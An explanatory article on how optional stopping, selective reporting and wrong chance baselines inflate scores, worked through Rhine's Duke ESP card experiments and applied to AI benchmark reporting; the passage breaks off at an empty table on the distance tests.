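# How optional stopping and selective reporting inflate scores in card-guessing tests and AI benchmarks

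## The Duke card tests and what they reported

Optional stopping means deciding when to end a test based on the results so far. Selective reporting means choosing which results to publish based on how they came out. Either practice can make a lucky score look like ability. In 1940 the mathematician William Feller criticized J. B. Rhine's card-guessing experiments at Duke University in North Carolina on both grounds, as the statistician Jessica Utts recounts in *Replication and Meta-Analysis in Parapsychology* (1991). The same criticisms now apply to AI benchmarks, the standard sets of problems developers use to score and rank their models.

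Rhine, a botanist by training, came to Duke in 1927 to work under the psychologist William McDougall. In 1930 he began testing people for extrasensory perception (ESP), by which he meant perception without the recognized senses. The term covered telepathy, the perception of another person's thoughts, and clairvoyance, the direct perception of objects or facts. *Extra-Sensory Perception* (Rhine, 1934) reported three years of results and brought him international attention. By the autumn of 1937 the Zenith Radio Corporation was sponsoring broadcast ESP experiments and Rhine's publisher was advertising packs of the cards, according to the *Guide to the Parapsychology Laboratory Records, 1893-1984* (2009) of Duke University's Rubenstein Library.

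### The deck and the procedures

The deck has 25 cards, five each of five symbols: a circle, a rectangle, a plus sign, a star and a set of wavy lines. Karl Zener, a colleague of Rhine's in the psychology department, suggested most of the symbols, and the cards are still named after him. Each guess is a trial, a correct guess is a hit, and one pass through the deck is a run. Utts likens such experiments to multiple-choice tests, because the subject picks every answer from a small set known in advance. Someone with no knowledge of the cards has a one-in-five chance of a hit on each trial, so the chance baseline, the score expected from guessing alone, is 20%, or 5 hits a run.

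The most common procedure tested clairvoyance. A shuffled and cut pack lay face down in front of the subject. The subject named the top card, the experimenter wrote down the call, and the card was removed, still face down, before the next call. After every 5 calls, or after all 25, the experimenter turned over the pile and compared each card with the written call. Nobody was supposed to see the face of a card before then, though the subject often handled the pack.

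Subjects also guessed "down through" the pack, naming all 25 cards in order while the stack stayed untouched. This took a minute or two, and only the edges of the cards and the back of the top one were visible.

Rhine used no cards in his tests of what he called pure telepathy, because a subject might have read a card by clairvoyance. In each trial, an agent, the person acting as sender, pictured one of the five symbols, and a tap on a telegraph key signaled the subject to guess it. The agent chose the order of the symbols five trials at a time and tried to avoid any natural pattern. The one-in-five baseline held only if the agent's choices were hard to predict.

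Most of the trials in the 1934 book differed from the popular picture of the tests. Duke University Libraries' *Early Studies in Parapsychology at Duke* gives that picture, in which a researcher holds up a card behind a barrier and the participant tries to sense it. Rhine put the number of pure clairvoyance trials, in which no agent was looking at the card, at 75,000 or more.

### Scoring a single run

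Scores from pure guessing vary around the expected 5 hits, and the standard deviation measures how far they typically fall from that value. For independent guesses it is the square root of n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of trials and p is the chance of a hit on each. For one run that gives √(25 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 2 hits. About 79% of runs by pure guessing have between 3 and 7 hits.

The z-score of a result is its distance from the expected value, counted in standard deviations. A run of 8 hits is 3 above the expected 5, and the standard deviation is 2, so its z-score is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen if only chance were at work. For 8 hits or more it is 0.11, so about one guessed run in nine does that well. The p-value is easily confused with the probability that the subject was guessing, which also depends on how plausible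 the alternatives were before the test began.

Rhine used an older unit, the probable error, which equals 0.6745 standard deviations, or 1.35 hits on a single run. Half of all chance results fall within one probable error of the expected value. Rhine divided each surplus by its probable error, called the result X, and treated an X of 4 as the threshold for significance. Multiplying X by 0.6745 gives a z-score, so his threshold was about 2.7 standard deviations. He gave the odds against a chance deviation at least that large, in either direction, as 142 to 1.

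| Hits in one run of 25 | z-score | Rhine's X | p-value (this many hits or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 0.017 |
| 11 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 0.006 |

A single run needed at least 11 hits to reach Rhine's threshold. A longer series can reach it with a much lower hit rate, because the number of extra hits expected from a real ability grows in proportion to the number of trials, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root. Ten hits in one run give a z-score of 2.5. Averaging ten hits per run over four runs gives 40 hits in 100 trials, against 20 expected by chance and a standard deviation of 4, which doubles the z-score to 5.

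### The totals to 1 August 1933

Rhine closed his book with a summary of all the five-choice trials up to 1 August 1933. The last column of the table below converts his figures into standard deviations.

| Subjects | Trials | Hits | Hits per 25 | Surplus over chance | Standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 18,100 | 4,200 | 5.8 | 580 | 10.8 |
| A. J. Linzmayer | 8,724 | 2,077 | 6.0 | 332 | 8.9 |
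| Charles Stuart | 14,700 | 3,575 | 6.1 | 635 | 13.1 |
| Hubert Pearce | 17,250 | 5,486 | 8.0 | 2,036 | 38.8 |
| Five other main subjects | 26,950 | 9,026 | 8.4 | 3,636 | 55.4 |
| All five-choice trials | 85,724 | 24,364 | 7.1 | 7,219 | 61.6 |

Another 5,450 trials used material with different odds, such as numerals and letters of the alphabet, and brought the count to 91,174.

The named subjects were all connected with Duke. Rhine picked out Linzmayer, a student, after classroom tests. Stuart, a student who became an assistant in the department, did most of his trials alone. Pearce was training for the Methodist ministry. The other five, June Bailey, T. Coleman Cooper, Sara Ownbey, May Frances Turner and George Zirkle, were also students, and they produced their 26,950 trials in less than a year. These five and Pearce produced 79% of the surplus in 52% of the trials.

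Averages over whole careers hide large differences in scoring. Linzmayer scored 9.9 per 25 in his first 600 regular trials but had dropped below 6 by the spring of 1933. Pearce's scores also varied with the procedure, averaging 9.4 when each card was removed from the pack after he called it, 7.4 when he called down through an untouched pack, and 7.1 in pure telepathy. Some of the totals also include trials that Rhine expected to go badly, such as runs under a sedative drug, and including them made his case harder to prove.

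Rhine's total includes 226 hits that never occurred. In 1,575 of the trials, Stuart and Pearce were trying to call the cards wrongly, and they made 202 hits where guessing would have given 315. Rhine openly counted this shortfall of 113 as a surplus of 113, reasoning that a person who can miss on purpose must know something about the cards. The actual number of correct calls was 24,138, or 7.0 per 25, which reduces the surplus over chance to 6,993.

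In a single run of 25 guesses, a surplus of 2.1 hits is barely more than one standard deviation, and chance alone produces 7 or more hits in about a fifth of runs. Rhine had 85,724 guesses, the equivalent of 3,429 runs. For that many guesses, the expected number of hits is 17,145 and the standard deviation is √(85,724 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 117. The surplus of 7,219 hits is therefore about 62 standard deviations, or 60 after the correction for deliberate misses. Stuart, who was a subject and also helped with the book's mathematics, estimated the matching p-value at roughly one in 10 to the 820th power.

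Pooling all the trials gave Rhine an X of 91, but he preferred to report 111, which he got by squaring the X of each group of results, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum. This method agrees with pooling when every group scores at the same rate. Otherwise it overstates the evidence, because squaring removes minus signs and so a poor group can never offset a good one. Ten groups of pure guesses combined this way would average an X of about 4.6, which is above Rhine's own threshold for significance. The choice of method doesn't affect whether chance could explain a pooled X of 91, but the same formula could mislead badly on small results.

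### What Rhine concluded

Rhine held that his work by itself had established ESP as "an actual and demonstrable occurrence." He considered and rejected five other explanations: chance, fraud, incompetence, unconscious use of the ordinary senses, and reasoning from cards already turned up. He also concluded that telepathy and clairvoyance work equally well. Four subjects who did both averaged 8.5 hits per 25 in telepathy and 8.9 in clairvoyance. He took this as a strong sign of a single underlying process, but did not call it established.

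Rhine argued that ESP does not travel like a wave because, by his summary, scores did not decline with distance. Pearce averaged 9.9 over 12 runs with the cards in a building 100 yards away, and Turner began a telepathy series at 250 miles with runs of 19, 16 and 16. The evidence was less uniform than Rhine's summary. In the clairvoyance tests Stuart gave Pearce in the summer of 1933, with each card removed after the call, Pearce averaged 6.3 across a table and 5.3 at 8 to 30 feet. Rhine thought the elaborate design had probably inhibited Pearce, and Pearce blamed exhaustion after the school year. Either may be right, but both men offered their explanations only after the scores were in.

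In 1937 Burton Camp, then president of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, told the press that Rhine's statistical analysis was "essentially valid" if the experiments had been run properly. The condition matters because a z-score of 62, though far outside anything luck produces in a fixed number of fair trials, would be just as large if the extra hits came from marked cards. Half a century earlier, as Utts describes, the economist F. Y. Edgeworth calculated a probability of 0.99996 against chance for some guessing experiments. He added that the mathematics "is silent as to the nature of that agency," and left the choice between illusion and a new law of nature to philosophy and common sense.

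### Card scores and benchmark scores

An AI benchmark score has the same form as a card score. Each attempt at an item is a trial, each correct answer is a hit, and the score is hits divided by items. The chance baseline is 25% for questions with four answer options and close to zero when the model must write out its own answer, though people usually want to compare a model with its rivals. Suppose model A answers 440 of 500 four-option questions correctly and model B answers 432. Guessing would give 125 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10, so both models are more than 30 standard deviations above chance. Whether A is better than B is much less certain. If each model had faced its own random draw of 500 comparable questions, the standard deviation of the gap between them would be about 10.6 questions, and the observed gap is only 8. Card tests are a good way to learn to separate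 well-supported claims from weak ones, because the task is simple, the baseline is easy to calculate, and critics have spent decades looking for ways the scores could have gone wrong. The comparison is limited because few people doubt that AI models can solve problems, whereas the Duke tests were meant to settle whether extrasensory perception existed at all.

A reader of either kind of claim has the same checks to run, and the order matters, since each one takes the earlier answers for granted:

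1. What would guessing alone, or an equally good rival, have scored?
2. Did the testers fix the number of trials in advance, or did they stop when the score suited them?
3. How many subjects, procedures or versions of a model did they try, and how did they choose the one they reported?
4. Which results did they leave out?
5. Could the answers have leaked to the subject or the model, or could recording errors or cheating have supplied the hits?
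6. Does the score hold up on new material and in other hands, as Rhine's did not when several other psychology departments tried the cards?

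## Working out what guessing alone would score

The chance baseline of 5 hits a run and the standard deviation of 2 depend on assumptions about the deck and about what the subject knew while guessing. If those assumptions are wrong, a subject who is only guessing can appear to have an ability.

### Independent guesses

The standard deviation of 2 comes from treating the 25 trials as independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds on another. If a hit counts as 1 and a miss as 0, each trial has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. The variances of independent trials add up, so the variance for the run is 25 × 0.16 = 4, and the standard deviation is the square root of that. The scores follow what statisticians call a binomial distribution.

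The assumption of independence fails for a real deck, which holds exactly five of each symbol. If the top card is a star, only four stars remain among the other 24 cards. Chester Kellogg, a psychologist at McGill University and Rhine's most persistent critic, based his main argument on this point, and Utts agrees that he was technically correct. The practical effect is small, because dependence between the cards changes the spread of scores but not their average.

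### Why the average stays at 5

In a 1938 article, *Rhine Experiment*, held in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, the science editor of the *New York Times* calculated the chance of a hit on the second card. Suppose a subject calls "star" for the first two cards. One time in five the first call is a hit, and the chance of a star on the second card drops to 4/24. Four times in five the first call is a miss, and the chance rises to 5/24. If the subject doesn't know whether the first call was a hit, the chance of a hit on the second is the weighted average of the two cases, (1 × 4/24 + 4 × 5/24) ÷ 5, which is exactly 1/5.

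In a well-shuffled deck, every position has one chance in five of holding any given symbol. The average hits at each position add up to the average total, even when trials depend on each other, so favoring one symbol doesn't raise a subject's average score. Rhine (1937), in *The First Serious Criticism (of the Duke Experiments)*, gave the extreme case of someone who calls "circle" 25 times and gets exactly 5 hits.

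Rhine also measured the baseline directly. He compared Pearce's first 1,000 calls with the recorded order of cards that Pearce had not been trying to name. The calls matched at a rate of 5.1 per 25, against 9.6 for the cards he was trying to name. This cross-check is useful because it keeps the subject's calling habits and removes only the link between each call and its own card. However, it can't show what caused the link, because a glimpse of the cards would raise the real score and leave the cross-check near 5, just as ESP would.

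### How calling habits change the spread

In a closed deck, the chance that two calls are both hits differs from the 1/25 that independence would give. Two calls of the same symbol both hit with probability 5/25 × 4/24 = 1/30, which is 1/150 lower. Two calls of different symbols both hit with probability 5/25 × 5/24 = 1/24, which is 1/600 higher. The variance of the run is 4 plus the sum of these differences over all 25 × 24 = 600 ordered pairs of calls.

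A subject who calls each symbol five times makes 100 pairs of matching calls and 500 pairs of different ones, so the variance is 4 − 100/150 + 500/600 = 25/6, or about 4.17. A subject who calls one symbol throughout makes 600 matching pairs, so the variance is 4 − 600/150 = 0.

| Calls in a run, without feedback | Expected hits | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each symbol five times | 5 | 4.17 | 2.04 |
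| Every call picked independently at random | 5 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Two symbols ten times each, a third five times | 5 | 3.33 | 1.83 |
| One symbol 25 times | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows the case with the largest variance. Diaconis and Graham note in *The Annals of Statistics* (1981) that this occurs when the guesser calls each symbol exactly as often as it appears in the deck. Kellogg had found a real error, but correcting it makes little difference to the result. If every one of Rhine's runs had this larger spread, his total would lie 60.4 standard deviations above chance instead of 61.6.

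### The statement of 1937

Kellogg's attack worried mathematicians as well as Rhine. According to Utts, Edward Huntington of Harvard thought another technical reply would only confuse the public and preferred a short announcement that the mathematical questions were settled. This led to the conditional approval that his former student Burton Camp gave the press in December 1937 on behalf of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics. Camp began by saying, "On the experimental side mathematicians, of course, have nothing to say," and ended by telling critics that a fair attack "must be on other than mathematical grounds."

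Many readers took this as an endorsement of how ESP researchers analyzed their data. Diaconis (1978), in *Statistical Problems in ESP Research*, found that position hard to justify. Diaconis, a statistician and professional magician, had watched more than a dozen ESP experiments and thought most were too loosely run for any simple model of chance to apply. The statement is sound as a reply to Kellogg, but it doesn't help readers decide whether a particular test met the conditions behind the baseline of 5. The most important condition is that the subject learns nothing about the cards during the run.

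### Unequal numbers of each symbol

The baseline also changes when the deck has unequal numbers of each symbol. Stevens (1939), in *Tests of significance for extra-sensory perception data*, worked out the mean and variance for decks of any composition. The mean is the number of times the subject called each symbol multiplied by the number of cards bearing it, summed over all the symbols and divided by the size of the deck. It is always 5 when the deck has five cards of each symbol, but a subject who calls "star" every time scores 9 if the deck has nine stars.

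Child and Kelly (1973), in *ESP with Unbalanced Decks*, needed this formula for 360 runs in which a symbol could appear on one to nine cards. At 5 hits a run, guessing would give 1,800 hits. Their subject tended to call the more common symbols more often, which raised the expected total to 1,830. The subject scored 1,902. That is 102 hits above 1,800, or 2.7 standard deviations on the binomial formula, but only 72 above 1,830, which Child and Kelly put at 1.94 standard deviations, just short of the usual 5% significance level. They regarded the subject's lean toward common symbols as a sign of ESP in its own right. For a reader who suspects that the subject had ordinary clues to the makeup of the decks, 1,830 is still the right baseline for judging whether the individual calls were well placed.

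### What feedback does to the average

Feedback is any information about earlier cards that reaches the subject before the run ends. If the experimenter shows each card after the call, the subject can keep count and always name the symbol with the most cards left. This strategy averages 8.65 hits a run without ESP. Over 25 runs, it would produce about 91 more hits than a baseline of 5 per run predicts, and anyone still using that baseline would report the score as 9 standard deviations above chance.

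Being told only "right" or "wrong" helps less. Diaconis describes a simple method in which the guesser calls one symbol until all five of its cards have turned up, then switches to another for the rest of the pack. This gets nearly six hits. The best strategy averages 6.63, but it is too complicated to state as a rule. Mary Ann Gatto of Bell Laboratories needed about 15 hours of computer time to find that average.

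Many of Rhine's runs fall between these cases, because his experimenters often checked the cards after every five calls. A subject who watched the check would know which cards were gone, and could score 7.44 hits a run on average by calling the most common remaining symbol for each new group of five.

| What the subject learns during the run | Highest average possible by guessing |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
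| Whether each call was right | 6.63 |
| The last five cards, after every fifth call | 7.44 |
| Each card, after the call | 8.65 |

Rhine argued that subjects could not reason their way to a better score because they did not know which of their calls had been correct. That is a good answer for runs checked at the end, but not for runs checked in fives in view of the subject. The 7.44 possible with that feedback is higher than the 7.1 he reported for all five-choice trials. Feedback is still a poor explanation for his results as a whole. Few people would play the best strategy for thousands of trials, and Pearce averaged 7.4 when he called down through an untouched pack and could learn nothing until the run ended. Pearce's 9.4 with cards removed one at a time is above even the 8.65 possible with full feedback.

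The problem disappears if the experimenter puts each card back and shuffles the pack before the next call. The chance of a hit is then one in five on every trial, whatever the subject has seen. Rhine wrote that during Pearce's streak of 25 straight hits, each card was checked after Pearce called it and put back in the pack, which was then cut. Feedback could not have helped Pearce if the cut hid the card's position.

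### Skill scoring

When a test has already included feedback, two obvious ways of scoring it both fail. Ignoring the feedback gives credit for card counting. Comparing the subject with the best possible strategy sets the bar too high for someone who never used the information. Diaconis and Graham proposed a method called skill scoring, which judges each guess by the odds the subject actually faced. Before each trial, calculate the probability that the subject's chosen call is right, given everything the subject has learned so far. Then subtract the sum of these probabilities from the number of hits:

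skill score = hits − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

A guesser without ESP has an expected skill score of zero under any strategy, good or bad.

Diaconis illustrates the skill score with ten cards numbered 1 to 10 and a guesser who hears "right" or "wrong" after each call. She first calls 1, which has a probability of 0.1, and is wrong. She then calls 9, which has a probability of 8/81, or 0.0988. This is slightly below 0.1 because ruling out card 1 from the first position makes it more likely to come next. Calling 1 again would have had a probability of 1/9. She ends with three hits, and the ten probabilities add up to 1.0874, so her skill score is 3 − 1.0874 = 1.9126. Subtracting the one hit expected without feedback would have given 2, and subtracting the best strategy's average of 1.72 hits would have given 1.28.

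Skill scoring can change how strong a result looks. In another example from Diaconis and Graham, a subject calls 14 of 20 red and black cards correctly while learning the result of each call. Ordinary binomial tables put the probability of 14 or more correct calls at 0.058, close to the usual 0.05 threshold. The skill score is 2.95, or 1.32 standard deviations above chance, and guessing alone would produce a score at least that high about 9% of the time.

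Skill scoring works only if the analyst knows what information the subject received. Diaconis suggests using it when a sender may have unconsciously revealed whether the last guess was right. He adds that no statistical analysis can make the data usable if the sender revealed the card itself during the trial.

### Feller's argument about shuffling

If a pack is poorly shuffled and keeps much of its old order, subjects who see the cards checked at the end of one run know something about the next. Feller raised this problem in 1940, alongside his objections to stopping rules and unreported results. He had found published records of decks before and after shuffling in which long strings of symbols stayed in the same order. The third edition of his *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications*, published in 1968, still described "unbelievably poor results of shuffling".

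Joseph Greenwood, a Duke mathematician, and Charles Stuart replied that matching strings are inevitable when a deck has only five symbols. The arithmetic supports them. Comparing every stretch of three cards in one perfectly shuffled deck with every stretch of three in another takes 23 × 23 = 529 comparisons. Each has about a 1 in 122 chance of a match, so about four match on average. For stretches of four, the average is 0.8. Greenwood and Stuart also built decks from a table of random numbers and found long matching strings in those too.

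Feller did not believe Greenwood and Stuart. Diaconis attributes this to a misunderstanding of how they had made their decks. They had used random numbers to shuffle a fixed set of 25 symbols, so every deck had exactly five of each kind. Feller thought they had used the random numbers to draw each symbol independently, a method that gives five of each in only about one deck in 478. His textbook sets this probability as an exercise, with a footnote that cites Greenwood and Stuart and remarks that random number tables are "occasionally miraculously obliging." Diaconis asked Feller's students and colleagues about the episode, and all of them said the mistakes were widely known.

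Diaconis's correction removes Feller's evidence for bad shuffling, but it does not prove that the shuffling was good. Rhine's cross-checks are more direct evidence, because some of them compared a subject's calls with the order of the deck in the previous run. A subject repeating a remembered order would have matched the old deck far more than 5 times in 25, but Rhine reported no important departure from 5. A position-by-position comparison could still miss such a pattern if a cut had shifted the whole sequence by several cards.

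### Many guessers with the same habits

In the Zenith radio broadcasts of 1937, thousands of listeners mailed in their guesses at a random sequence. The proportion of correct guesses was highly significant on the assumption that each listener guessed at random, but Diaconis considers the result largely a statistical artifact. People asked to make up a random sequence tend to favor the same patterns, so many listeners can be right together when the target happens to match a popular one.

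Suppose 10,000 listeners each guess a single card with five possible symbols, and the shares choosing each symbol are 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. If the broadcaster picks the target at random, with each symbol equally likely, the average is still 2,000 hits. The binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 40, but the true figure is about 700, because the number of hits will be about 3,000, 2,500, 2,000, 1,500 or 1,000, depending on the target. One time in five, the target is the most popular symbol, and the result looks 25 standard deviations above chance by the binomial figure. Adding listeners doesn't fix this, because they are all guessing the same card.

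AI tests have the same problem when developers ask a model the same 100 questions 50 times. The 5,000 answers give a precise estimate of the model's score on those 100 questions but a much less precise estimate of its score on another set, because a question that happens to suit the model counts in its favor 50 times.

### Turing's telepath

Card guessing entered the early discussion of machine intelligence through *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which proposed the imitation game. An interrogator questions a person and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was "overwhelming" and saw that telepathy threatened his test. In his example, the interrogator holds up cards and asks for the suit. A telepathic man is right 130 times in 400, while the computer "perhaps gets 104 right," so the interrogator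 identifies them correctly.

Guessing the suits of 400 cards gives 100 hits on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 8.7. The man's 130 is 3.5 standard deviations above that average, and guessing produces a score at least that high in about one series in 2,200. The computer's 104 is unremarkable, since about a third of guessed series do at least as well. The interrogator would have a weaker case from comparing the two scores alone, because the computer's score, unlike the calculated average, is subject to chance. If both players were guessing, the gap between their scores would have a standard deviation of 12.2, so a gap of 26 is only 2.1 standard deviations.

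Turing then questioned the 25% baseline. If the computer chose its answers with a random number generator, the interrogator might influence the generator by psychokinesis, the supposed ability to affect objects with the mind, and the computer would score above 25% too. He suggested putting the competitors in a "telepathy-proof room."

### Baselines for AI tests

The 25% baseline for four-option questions holds only if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions. If they are not, Stevens's rule for unbalanced decks applies. Suppose C is correct in 80 of 200 questions and A, B and D in 40 each. A program that always prints C scores 40% without reading the questions. Test makers can fix this by shuffling the options, but if 70% of the answers on a yes-or-no test are "yes," the baseline is 70% even after shuffling.

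The wording of the options can also reveal answers, for example when the correct one is longer or more carefully qualified than the others. To measure this, testers can delete the questions and have the model choose from the options alone. If a model scores 70% on the full test and 40% without the questions, reading the questions added 30 points, not the 45 you would get by subtracting a 25% guessing baseline. But some of the 40% may come from contamination, where the test appeared in the model's training data, and some from real knowledge, since a well-informed reader can often work out the question from the options.

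The baseline for an agent, a model that carries out tasks by taking actions in software, is the score it would get by doing nothing. If a test has 100 customer-service requests and company policy forbids 30 of them, the database should stay unchanged in those 30 cases. A grader that checks only the database would therefore give a program that never acts a score of 30%. An agent that scores 44% might have completed as few as 14 of the 70 tasks that require action, or as many as 44. Running a program that does nothing through the grader reveals the baseline, and scoring the two kinds of task separately shows how many of the 70 the agent completed.

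The baseline is higher when developers make several attempts and report the best. The best of ten guessed runs through the Duke deck averages 8.2 hits. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) applies this reasoning to tests in which a language model learns a classification task from instructions and examples in its prompt. Researchers often try many prompts on a small set of questions and keep the top score. With 100 yes-or-no questions and ten prompts, the best of ten random guessers averages nearly 58%. A best prompt that scores 57% has therefore done no better than guessing, even though it beats 50%.

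The paper recommends leaving the final test set untouched unless the best prompt beats this expected maximum on the questions used for choosing prompts. Applying the rule requires knowing the number of attempts, which papers seldom report. In a random sample of 20 papers on the method from a 2023 conference, three stated that they reported the highest accuracy over several prompts, and only one of them gave the number of times it had used the validation questions.

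## Deciding when to stop testing

A p-value is accurate only if the tester would have stopped at the same point whatever the cards had shown. When a good score is the reason for stopping, the p-value is too small, even with the right baseline. Feller suggested in 1940 that some of the more striking card-guessing results might have come from ending a series at a favorable stage. This can happen, but it matters most for short series with modest scores and hardly at all for a surplus as large as Rhine's.

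### Why a running z-score crosses any fixed line

Suppose a subject is only guessing, and the tester recalculates the z-score as the trials come in, hoping it will pass 1.96. If the tester looked only once, the z-score would be at least 1.96 from zero, in either direction, 5% of the time by chance.

When a series of trials is made 100 times longer, the early trials make up only 1% of it. The z-score of the whole series is one-tenth of the earlier z-score plus 0.995 times the z-score of the added trials alone, so it is almost a fresh draw, with its own 5% chance of crossing the line. A tester who keeps making the series 100 times longer can have as many fresh draws as he likes, and one of them will eventually cross the line, even if the line is at 3 or 10.

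This also explains why the wait is so long, since each fresh draw takes 100 times as many trials as the one before. The exact rate comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem of Aleksandr Khinchin and Andrey Kolmogorov. Erdős (1942), in *On the Law of the Iterated Logarithm*, restates it for the binary digits of a random number. As the number of guesses n grows, the peaks of the z-score keep returning to about √(2 ln ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. That is 2.0 at a thousand trials, 2.3 at a million, 2.5 at a billion and 3 at about 10³⁹. The formula describes the long run, so a z-score can rise well above it early on.

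### How quickly false positives build up

Most testers stop long before a billion trials, so the first ten or hundred looks matter more than later ones. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Brian Rowe calculated the false-positive rates in 1969. The table gives their figures as reproduced in Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003). The figures are for a comparison of two equally good treatments, with a test at the nominal 5% level after every matched pair of subjects.

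| Number of looks | False positives, measured outcomes | False positives, either-or outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |

The rates in the last column are lower because a few either-or results can't reach the 5% level. Even if the first five pairs all favor the same treatment, the p-value is 0.0625, so nobody can claim significance before the sixth pair. The total from a whole run of cards can take many values, so the rate for a tester who looks after every run is closer to those in the middle column.

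Ludbrook, a surgeon at the University of Melbourne, thought the practice was common in laboratories. Researchers guess at a sample size, find that the result is not quite significant, do a few more experiments and test again, until the p-value reaches 0.05 or they give up. When he told them this was bad statistics, they were surprised.

Rhine's threshold, an X of 4, was stricter than 5%: it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007. By Ludbrook's figures, a tester who looks 20 times and requires a p-value of 0.008 each time has a 5% chance of a false positive overall. Someone who used Rhine's threshold and looked after each of 20 runs would therefore have a slightly less than 5% chance of a false positive. That rate is tolerable, but it is several times the 1 in 143 that Rhine's quoted odds imply.

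### What stopping does to averages and totals

In the smallest example of optional stopping, a guesser makes one call and stops if it is a hit. If it is a miss, the guesser makes a second and final call.

| Result | Probability | Hits | Trials | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Miss, then hit | 0.16 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Miss, then miss | 0.64 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

The hit rates of the series average 0.20 × 100% + 0.16 × 50%, or 28%. But 100 such series would produce, on average, 36 hits in 180 trials, or 20%. The average of the rates is too high because it gives a one-trial series, which always ends in a hit, the same weight as a two-trial series. Dividing total hits by total trials removes this bias.

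Under almost any stopping rule, the expected surplus of hits over chance is zero. The tester decides whether to take another trial before seeing its result, so each trial still has a one-in-five chance of a hit. Each trial's expected surplus is therefore zero, and so is the expected total. In theory, a guesser who continues until he is ahead is an exception, because he will eventually get ahead, but the expected length of that series is infinite. If the tester sets any limit on the number of trials, the rare series that reach the limit far behind cancel out the many small wins.

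Rhine's pooled hit rate, counting only correct calls, was 28.2%. It is almost the same as the 28% in the example only by coincidence, because his figure is total hits divided by total trials, which optional stopping would leave at 20%.

*Tricking the Trickster* (Radin, 2019) describes a very large test of the same principle, using two online guessing games with five choices. Players saw the result of each trial and could quit whenever they liked. Radin, a parapsychologist, expected people who were doing badly to leave early and people who were doing well to stay. Over 18 years the games collected 114 million trials, and the combined hit rate was 20.0001%, which is 0.025 standard deviations from chance.

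Stopping can still distort other measures from the same data. Radin also counted how often a hit followed a miss, or a miss followed a hit, among trials on which a player had chosen the same position on the screen. By chance, 32% of pairs should alternate in this way. The observed rate was 32.05%, which is 11 standard deviations too high, and he proposed that an unconscious process hides psychic ability. But a pair that begins with a hit alternates 80% of the time, compared with 20% for a pair that begins with a miss. The last trial in a session doesn't begin a pair, so if players quit slightly more often after a miss, too many pairs will begin with a hit, which raises the alternation rate. This would explain the whole effect if players were only about 0.5% more likely to continue after a hit than after a miss. Radin's control tests found no sign that stopping was responsible, but they would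 have had to detect a very slight habit.

### When the Duke testers stopped

In his book, Rhine openly explains why he ended particular series. In the fall of 1930 he and a colleague, the psychologist Helge Lundholm, tested 30 people under hypnosis. Their best group of trials used the digits 0 to 9 and gave 65 hits in 530, against 53 expected, for an X of 2.6 (a z-score of 1.7). Rhine remarked that twice as many trials with the same hit rate would have brought the series close to significance. The X would have been 3.6. A tester seeking significance would have continued, but they stopped because the procedure was slow and people scored about as well awake.

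Stuart made 7,500 trials on himself in the school year of 1931–32. He scored 180 hits in the first 500, or 9 per 25, and then declined unevenly to around 5.4. After 150 trials slightly below chance, he discussed this with Rhine and stopped. Rhine wrote that they wanted to preserve his "full capacity." That summer Rhine asked him by letter to try again. Stuart made 2,100 more trials, averaging 7.3 per 25 in the first 400 and 4.8 in the last 100, and then stopped again. Turner made two runs for Rhine while recovering from an illness and scored 5 and 4. Rhine wrote that she went no further "because she did not like to score low."

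In these cases the testers stopped after poor scores, the opposite of what Feller assumed in his objection. For someone who is only guessing, this rule lowers the average of the hit rates, so Rhine's rule could not have produced his surplus from lucky guesses. If the guesser in the two-trial example instead stops after a miss and continues after a hit, the average falls to 12%, while the pooled rate stays at 20%.

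Stopping when Stuart's scores faded could have kept later trials from diluting a surplus he already had. His 7,500 trials gave a surplus of 315 hits and a z-score of 9.1. Another 7,500 trials at the chance level would have left the surplus at 315 on average and cut the z-score to 6.4. If his early scores came from a real ability, or from a flaw in the procedure, stopping when they faded also meant that more of his trials came from his good periods. His average is therefore a poor guide to how he would have scored over a period fixed in advance.

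Choosing where to start counting can have the same effect as choosing where to stop. On 26 June 1933 Cooper scored 6, 4 and 4 in his first three telepathy runs, then 8, 11 and 11 in the next three. To compare his telepathy with his clairvoyance that day, Rhine used only the last three runs, which average 10, whereas all six average 7.3. Rhine printed both figures and said he would have treated the matter differently if the comparison had been evidence for ESP itself. He kept the low runs in his totals.

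An appendix to the book advises people who want to repeat the experiments. In the seventh of its twelve suggestions, Rhine warned them not to "stop with only 25 or 50 or even 100 trials per subject," because most of his good subjects had scored worst in their first 50 to 100. He also asked for several sittings, since most people needed time to adjust. The suggestion sets a minimum length but no maximum. The tenth suggestion is to check the calls after every five, and the eleventh is to stop when the subject wants to, or even sooner. Subjects who have just seen a bad score are likely to want to stop, so following all three suggestions would produce series whose length depended on the results. Rhine said the suggestions were for getting the phenomenon to appear, and that investigators could tighten conditions before drawing conclusions.

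### The distance tests

The most dramatic short series in the book is the telepathy test that Turner and Ownbey carried out in July 1933, about 250 miles apart, with Ownbey as the agent. They worked by the clock, leaving five minutes between calls at first and later three. After a short rest they also tried clairvoyance. Ownbey placed each card on a book in Asheville, North Carolina, without looking at its symbol, and Turner called it from Wilson, in the same state.

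| Run | Telepathy: hits | Telepathy: z-score so far | Cards: hits | Cards: z-score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
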